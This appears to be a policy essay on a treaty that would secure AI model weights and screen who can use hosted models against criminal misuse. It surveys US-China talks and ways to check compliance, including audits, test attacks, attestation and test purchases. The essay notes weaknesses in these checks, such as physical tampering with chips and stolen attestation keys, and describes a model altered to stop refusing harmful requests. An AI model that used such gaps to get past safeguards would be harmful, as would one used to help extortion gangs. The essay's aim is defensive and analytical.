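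Countries that do badly can end up on FATF's public "grey list", or on its "black list", which has recently held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Foreign banks then become wary of them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has nothing comparable, although the resolution's rules are binding and FATF's are not.

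FATF has been better at getting laws passed than at stopping crime. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most scored much lower on how well these worked in practice. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities probably seize about 0.2% of the money criminals launder through the financial system. Many banks have also dropped charities, money-transfer firms and customers in poor countries because checking them costs more than they bring in. AI companies that had to check their users would have the same incentive to drop customers who bring in little revenue, such as a researcher in Malawi.

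Peer reviews and lists could work for companies that host models, with two reservations. First, nearly every country needs foreign banks, but not every country depends as much on foreign AI. A small country with a careless hosting company would probably mind losing access to frontier models, chips and cloud services, but China would mind much less because it has its own models. Second, a money launderer usually wants the money back in a respectable bank, where someone may ask about a transfer from a listed country, while an extortion gang only needs answers from a model and can use them without passing another check.

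### Export-control lists

Exporting states also coordinate their controls. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and each then decides for itself which exports to license. The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological items. China belongs to neither group. Any one member can block a change to Wassenaar's list. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several other members have acted outside the arrangement to introduce matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chips.

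Wassenaar members added hacking software to their export control list in 2013. When the US government proposed rules to implement this in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need a license to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the United States issued its rule only in 2021. Drafters of an AI treaty should include such exemptions from the start, since hospitals protecting their computers and extortionists attacking them want much the same help from a model.

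The United States tried the same approach in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Epoch AI dates the first notable model above the threshold to February 2025, so the rule may not have covered any model in use when it was published.

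In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was another export control imposed without coordination with other countries.

Control lists would give treaty members a common definition of which weights need protection, and members could update them without ratifying a new treaty. They would be less useful for controlling access, because Wassenaar's controls don't apply to software or technology in the public domain, which would probably include published weights, and export controls are poorly suited to hosted models. A list could therefore help prevent someone from smuggling weights on a hard drive, but a criminal gang's use of a hosted model would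 need a separate rule.

### What the published proposals would do

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closest to the approach considered here, but it is advice to governments and contains no treaty text. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an international body to certify how well each country regulates AI.

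Other proposals focus more on AI systems that escape human control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which members would pause development if the risk became unacceptable. In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

| Proposal | What it would do about weights | What it would do about access | Main lever |
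|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Guard them against theft and keep dangerous ones unpublished | Safeguards, with customer checks for sensitive uses | Each state's own interest in security |
| *Chips for Peace* | Leave protection to national regulation | Share the benefits of safe systems with members | Supply of chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Set standards that national regulators apply | The same | Trade with certified countries |
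| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audit security above a computing threshold | Secondary to oversight of development | Power to pause development |
| MIRI's draft | Secondary to limits on training and research | Let people keep using many existing models | Monitoring of chips |

The last two proposals would do fairly little about the gang, because it could still use models that already exist, and auditing a developer's security does not affect what the developer sells. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's security audits would still be worth copying, because they apply to any developer above the threshold without requiring proof that a model is dangerous.

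The certification scheme could be adapted to license hosts. Each state would license the companies that run covered models for customers and require them to check those customers. An international body would review the state's licensing as FATF reviews banking supervision. Trager and colleagues propose that members refuse to export specialized chips to uncertified countries or import products made with uncertified AI. These restrictions would have more force than a reprimand, but members would probably hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty on a country over one careless hosting company. The scheme also would not cover anyone who can run a downloaded model at home.

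The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It does not set rules for securing model weights or checking who uses a model.

### The American plan of May 2026

The first attempt at official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted to discuss export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Later that year the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

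Talks resumed because Mythos's ability to find software flaws worried both governments. On May 14, 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a plan explicitly aimed at terrorists and criminals. In an interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He added that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead.

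Bessent did not specify which models, or whether getting hold of one meant stealing it, downloading it or opening an account. If it included downloading, China would have had to stop its companies from publishing strong models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3 ten weeks later. China's announcement promised a dialogue between the governments but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

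Kyle Chan describes what such a protocol might contain in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University. Chan wants the two countries to:

- agree on common safety guidelines, including limits on what models may say about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons;
- tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models, with examples of their prompts and methods;
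- set up emergency channels, partly so that a group which disguises its attack as the other country's work does not start a crisis.

The common guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal refused by an American model tries a Chinese one. ARTEX users did much the same this year when they chose DeepSeek. Information-sharing would probably be the easiest place to start, because the American and Chinese governments already cooperate against online fraud and drug trafficking, though Chan admits that past cooperation between their police forces was limited.

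### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported a delay to September. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump.

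President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on September 26 both governments confirmed an agreement to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

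If criminals stole the weights of a Chinese model, Beijing could use the U.S.-China channel to warn Washington, but it would not have to. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Adding the 72-hour deadline proposed earlier for thefts would take only a small change to the text, but it would require both governments to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, which may be why the agreement has no deadline.

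Meanwhile, Trump was saying the opposite in public. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to remain under human control.

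### The companies at the Security Council

The UN Security Council also discussed AI that week. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the Council's first formal meeting on the subject to July 2023, under a British presidency. The September 23, 2026 discussion was unusual because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI came to ask for rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next develop ways to verify each other's commitments, then a global alert system. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he also asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reports of incidents.

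Amodei's first step would add little law by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from making biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making them. The step would be useful mainly as a basis for later ones, because governments that had agreed on the ban could go on to agree which models threaten it and what the developers of those models must do. Common testing standards would matter more than the ban for duties on weights and access, since most of those duties depend on a test result.

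Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain from such rules. Roytburg notes that both sell closed models, and that the requirements they want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that he was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself.

The governments were divided. France, which had convened the meeting, compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation. Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global governance structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and warned against forcing them to take sides. A new resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 looks unlikely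 for now, because either the United States or China could veto it.

### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control.

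The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. Neither side reported anything about securing model weights or screening users, although in May Bessent had presented non-state actors' access to models as the protocol's main concern. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His proposed remedy was for American companies to stay ahead, which would not protect a hospital because a criminal gang could still attack it with a Chinese model.

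The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Six months of talks have produced a dialogue and a channel, but no public commitment that would change how any company guards its weights or chooses its customers.

### Binding duties or technical exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue against a treaty and even against shared norms. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks. Neither side would promise anything in return for what the other does.

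Their main reason is that negotiations turn safety into a concession to be traded. China can ask for chips in exchange, and the United States can use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. They would therefore keep export controls, access to American models and pressure over open-source policy off the agenda. Their example of what can work is the declaration on nuclear weapons, because each country would have kept humans in charge of those weapons anyway. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides have built some trust.

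Other experts want more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would put some limits on both countries' AI development, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes for agreed red lines on model theft and use by non-state actors. In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng argues the two countries should first agree on red lines, then take them to the United Nations, where they could grow into a non-proliferation regime for AI.

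Whether countries need a binding promise or only an exchange of methods depends on the duty. Governments want their own companies' weights guarded whatever other countries do, so exchanging security methods could achieve a good deal. Customer checks are harder to leave to each country, because a company that asks for a passport may lose customers to one that does not. Decisions about publishing weights are even harder to leave to each country. A Chinese developer gains users and attention by publishing, while many of the victims of misuse are in the United States or South Korea. Chinese officials already know this, and better tests will not change who is harmed, so a binding promise on publication would add something that exchange cannot.

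That is also the promise China is least likely to make soon, and demanding it at the first meeting might well have ended the talks. DeepSeek's short-lived policy offers some support to both sides. The company set limits on publishing its own models without any treaty, but it could take the document down a day later without breaking a promise.

Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings essays, doubts that enforcement would work. Laboratories and computers are harder to find than nuclear programs, which have large, distinctive sites, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined that convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program. A binding duty that nobody checks may therefore be worth little more than the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander prefer, and it could be worse if it made other states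 less vigilant.

### The fear of exclusion

Countries without frontier AI companies worry that rules written to stop criminals will also cut off their own access. At the Security Council, Pakistan said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". It had raised a related objection in 2004, when it voted for Resolution 1540 but questioned the Council's right to legislate for the whole world.

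These countries gained another forum in July 2026, when China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined, and that China presents the organization as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Chinese scholars make a similar case. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of technological powers, and against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and cloud services. Qi Haotian, writing for Brookings, says that poorer countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to police it, so they need help with enforcement more than they need restrictions.

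China benefits from this argument, because its companies supply the open models. But the precedents give the complaint some basis. FATF's standards led banks to drop customers in poor countries, and the 2025 rule on weights divided countries into favored and less favored buyers. Many developing countries in the NPT have long complained that suppliers cared more about controlling exports than about sharing peaceful nuclear technology.

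*Chips for Peace* and Resolution 1540 both suggest remedies. Members could promise model access on published terms to verified hospitals and researchers in poorer countries. They could also pay for security and customer checks that those countries cannot afford. The resolution only invites richer states to offer such help, so poorer states depend on goodwill. An AI treaty could require the help, perhaps with funding from the companies that sell the models.

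The wealthier members would have a selfish reason to agree, because a government excluded from the treaty would have little incentive to restrain its own open-weight developers and could make itself popular by paying for their next model.

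## Checking compliance without exposing the weights

A government that joins a treaty on weights and access makes promises on behalf of companies whose sites the other members mostly cannot enter. Those members will want evidence that the companies guard their weights and check their customers, and collecting it must not make the weights easier to steal. Researchers have mostly studied the harder problem of how governments could catch each other breaking rules on large-scale AI when the violator has a state's resources for hiding it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) both address this problem. Their methods are useful for checking that weights are guarded, but attempts to buy radioactive material and shell companies under false names offer more lessons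 for verifying customer checks.

### Audits and test attacks

An auditor of weight security would visit the data center, compare the copies there with the register, and look at who can read them and how much data leaves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but auditors have no agreed procedure to follow. According to *AI Security Priorities*, security standards for AI have multiplied while practical ways to check that a company meets them have not. (Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments, so they would gain from a rule requiring them. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.)

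A company can also fix or hide violations before a visit. The same paper suggests learning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Stationing inspectors at every company that holds covered weights would be excessive, but it would be reasonable at the few sites with the most dangerous models.

Test attacks show whether the protections work. A hired team tries to break in as a criminal would, preferably to steal a decoy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft does not create another copy. *AI Security Priorities* finds that companies can already buy tests that imitate persistent non-state attackers, though often at a high price. It also finds that no commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states. The available tests are therefore roughly strong enough for a treaty that requires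 SL3, the protection meant to stop criminals and insiders.

Companies often underfund such teams or forbid the attacks most likely to succeed. A treaty body could instead choose the team from an agreed list, after each government has struck off the names it distrusts. The paper also proposes tests run by governments, which know more about real attackers. Flaws would have to be repaired by a deadline, such as two weeks for an urgent one, and then tested again.

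### A few declared sites

Inspectors could check compliance much more thoroughly if each model's weights stayed in a few declared data centers. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to know everywhere a model is running. In 2024 they rated its feasibility "medium" and expected it to take one to five years, because the security would have to hold even against the country that runs the data center. It would also restrict business, since developers like Anthropic sell their models through several cloud companies.

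Inspecting declared sites, like keeping a register of copies, cannot reveal a secret copy that left before the first inspection, but whoever made that copy may talk. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programs and staff interviews within a year. They suggest guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and holding interviews in neutral places. Baker and colleagues caution that these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people would probably know about a secret copy, which one person can make, than about the secret training of a frontier model, which takes a large workforce.

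### Hardware that reports what it runs

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep data encrypted while a computer works on it. It also allows attestation, in which the chip proves to someone elsewhere what software it is running. For model weights, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key.
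3. A distant verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are right, the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The machine's operators never see the weights in readable form. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft service that already works similarly and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions are allowed to run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small model and near zero for a larger one.

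In April 2026, Ansari still considered the lack of support for several linked chips the main limitation, since large models need more than one chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of chips that also encrypts the connections between them.

Attestation can also show roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But if someone extracts the chip's key, another device can reply in its place.

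The owner of the building is best placed to attack the chips physically. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, makers of these chips have given up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Cloud customers may accept this because they mostly fear hackers and dishonest administrators, but it is a serious weakness when the inspected party has the chips on its own premises and unlimited time.

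*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed unit that releases only the model's answers. According to the paper, a finished product would probably take several years. The module would not stop distillation, and neither it nor today's chips can prove that no other copy of the weights exists.

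| Method | Where it stands | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Possible now, without agreed procedures | Lapses between visits |
| Test attacks | On sale for criminal-level attackers | Attacks by the most capable states |
| Few declared sites | Proposal, 1–5 years by a 2024 estimate | Copies made earlier |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible within a year | Secrets that few people share |
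| Confidential computing | On sale | Physical tampering by the owner |
| Secure weight module | Proposal, several years away | Distillation, copies elsewhere |

### How an inspection can help a thief

An inspector who can log in to twenty developers' systems is a more attractive target for attackers than any one developer. If the inspectorate also keeps copies of the weights for testing, they could leak from there too. The report of a successful test attack is also dangerous, because attackers could use it to break in until the company fixes the flaws.

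The inspectorate should therefore hold neither weights nor passwords. Inspectors could read logs on the company's premises and leave with a short list of results. The full report of a test attack could stay with the company and its government, while other members learn only the grade, the date and whether the company passed the second test. Those members would have less evidence, and a government could shield a favored company by exaggerating its grade. A member with doubts could ask for a new test attack by a different team.

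Rival governments will worry that inspections may expose their training methods or military work as well as the weights. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers apart from sensitive military sites.

### Auditing customer records

An auditor of customer checks needs to know whether the company checked each person, but seldom who that person is. The auditor could pick account numbers at random and ask for each record with the name and face removed, leaving the document type, date, risk tier and reason for approval. The member state's own privacy regulator could look at a few complete records to check that the company has not invented them.

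The auditor doesn't need a large sample. If a company has failed to check 5% of its customers, the probability that 60 random records include at least one unchecked customer is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If it has missed 0.5%, the auditor needs about 600 records for the same confidence. But this works only for accounts on the company's list, and a dishonest company would leave a criminal gang's account off it.

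### Test purchases

A test buyer approaches the company under a false identity, as a criminal would, to see what it will sell. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how GAO, the US government's auditor, used shell companies and forged licenses to buy radioactive material from two vendors, then refused the deliveries when they arrived. In an earlier test, GAO applied to regulators for real licenses in the name of a fake company and succeeded once in three attempts, according to White (2016), who worked at the NRC. If states license the hosts of AI models, testers should try the licensing office as well.

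The largest such test looked at firms that set up shell companies. FATF's rules require these firms to identify their customers. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms were less likely to comply when the researchers offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

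Sharman (2014), one of the researchers, adds in *Global Shell Games* that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules much better than firms in rich countries, and that a country's FATF rating barely predicted how its firms behaved. FATF was still working out how to measure effectiveness at the time, so its newer ratings may be more accurate. Still, an AI treaty that relied on peer review alone could easily give good ratings to countries whose firms don't comply, so test purchases should count toward the rating.

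Sellers of synthetic DNA did even worse. Esvelt (2024) testified to the US Senate that 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments of a dangerous virus's DNA ordered under a pseudonym with the FBI's approval. The US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bill introduced in January 2026, would have regulators test DNA companies at random intervals and withdraw approval from those that keep failing. The same clause would also suit companies that host AI models.

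A weakness can go unrepaired for years after it is found. As of March 2026, nearly four years after GAO's purchases, the NRC had not required vendors to verify licenses for that quantity of material with the issuing authority.

### Shared tests of safeguards and reports of banned users

A host may identify every customer properly and still run a model that helps them with anything. Two governments could agree on a set of harmful requests, send them to each other's hosted models and compare how many each model fulfils. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties in evaluating another country's model: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing a test that measures what it should. Attestation could help with the first two by showing that the tested version is the one customers use.

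Without such hardware, testers can use the public service, but Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider might recognize them by their questions or internet addresses and behave better for them. Testers should therefore also use ordinary paid accounts. These tests would still not cover services that the provider does not offer to the public.

Providers could also report how many applicants they refused and how many users they banned, and why. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) continues two years of threat reports from the company, but OpenAI chooses which cases to describe. A treaty could require complete counts with the names removed. These counts would be hard to interpret alone, because a host that bans nobody may have only honest customers or may not be looking for misuse. A host that bans far fewer users than others of its size would be a good candidate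 for a test purchase.

Bans also do not always last. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a maker of AI teddy bears, but FoloToy kept advertising OpenAI's models. OpenAI insisted that the ban still stood. Futurism's *Model Behavior* considers it quite possible that FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, though the toymaker may have lied about which model it used. A tester could settle such doubts by getting banned on purpose and applying again.

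### The host that no audit sees

Suppose a member state has twelve licensed hosts and passes every audit. A thirteenth company operates there without a license. It has four employees and owns 64 chips, on which it runs a strong published model that somebody has altered so it no longer refuses harmful requests. The company sells access to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency, including the extortion gang.

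Weight inspectors have nothing to find, because the weights are public. Even if the weights had been stolen, the stolen copy would not be at a declared site. Attestation covers only machines that their owners have enrolled. Baker and colleagues' methods are for activities that use thousands of chips over months, and they doubt that whistleblowers would reliably expose an operation this small. The records auditor visits only the twelve companies on the list. Other providers' reports may show that they banned the gang, but not where it went next.

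Inspectors making a test purchase would find the host, because a company that sells to strangers has to let strangers find it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes illicit resellers with professional-looking websites. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how to search for unofficial sellers systematically. They collected the internet addresses of unofficial services from code that accompanied research papers, looked for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated this until they found nothing new. They found 17 services, 15 of them run by people who did not disclose their identities. Inspectors could search advertisements and criminal forums in the same way.

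Suppose their search finds 50 sellers and they buy from ten chosen at random each month. They have a 20% chance of reaching the unchecked host in any month, and a 74% chance within six months (1 − 0.8^6). If they first compare the sellers with the license register and find that 20 have no license, choosing their ten from those raises the chance to 50% a month and 98% within six months.

The purchase is still necessary, because a seller may not supply what it advertises. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections sold by three of the 17 services, comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model. Such comparisons give only probable evidence, so the inspectors' case should rest on what the host did. Inspectors could ask the host for help breaking into a computer that they own themselves. If the host helps without identifying the customer, it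 hardly matters exactly which model it used.

The inspectors then give the evidence to the state, which closes the host or explains why it hasn't. Any country could leave one host unchecked, but a government that ignores the evidence for a month is breaking the treaty. Inspectors should keep looking after a host is closed, since its owner can reopen under a new name within days.

Inspectors from any member state can make test purchases online without entering the host's country, and its government cannot warn the host. The treaty would have to authorize these purchases, since buying under a false name may be illegal. A host that sells only to people whom existing customers recommend reaches fewer gangs, but test purchases from it will probably fail. Police informants would then have to find the host, or investigators would have to trace an attack back to the machines that ran the model.

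### How much assurance is enough

In a treaty between rivals, each side wants near certainty that the other is complying, because one hidden project could give the cheater a decisive advantage. Ansari argues that even there, governments should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. An agreement against criminals can usually work with less certainty. Most governments do not want extortionists to have these models, so inspectors mainly have to find carelessness, which people hide less well than deliberate violations. The harm also grows with the number of unchecked hosts and how long they stay open. Finding most of them within six months would make criminals' access expensive and unreliable, even if a few were never found.

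For models that help with hacking, compliance checks would include yearly audits, test attacks at the level of a crime syndicate, and regular test purchases. These can all begin without new hardware. A government could defeat the audits if it tried, but doing so would risk attacks on its own hospitals.

Some governments tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners, and a few might arm a group deliberately. Test purchases can detect a host that such a government shelters, as long as the host sells to strangers. They can't detect an official who hands over a hard drive of model weights, so the other treaty members would depend on their intelligence services to find out.

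This standard is too low for a model that could help a small group start an epidemic, because a single missed copy may be enough to cause one. For those models, members should insist that the weights be kept at only a handful of sites, with resident inspectors and attesting hardware, from the day training ends. They would still have to rely partly on trust that no secret copy exists.
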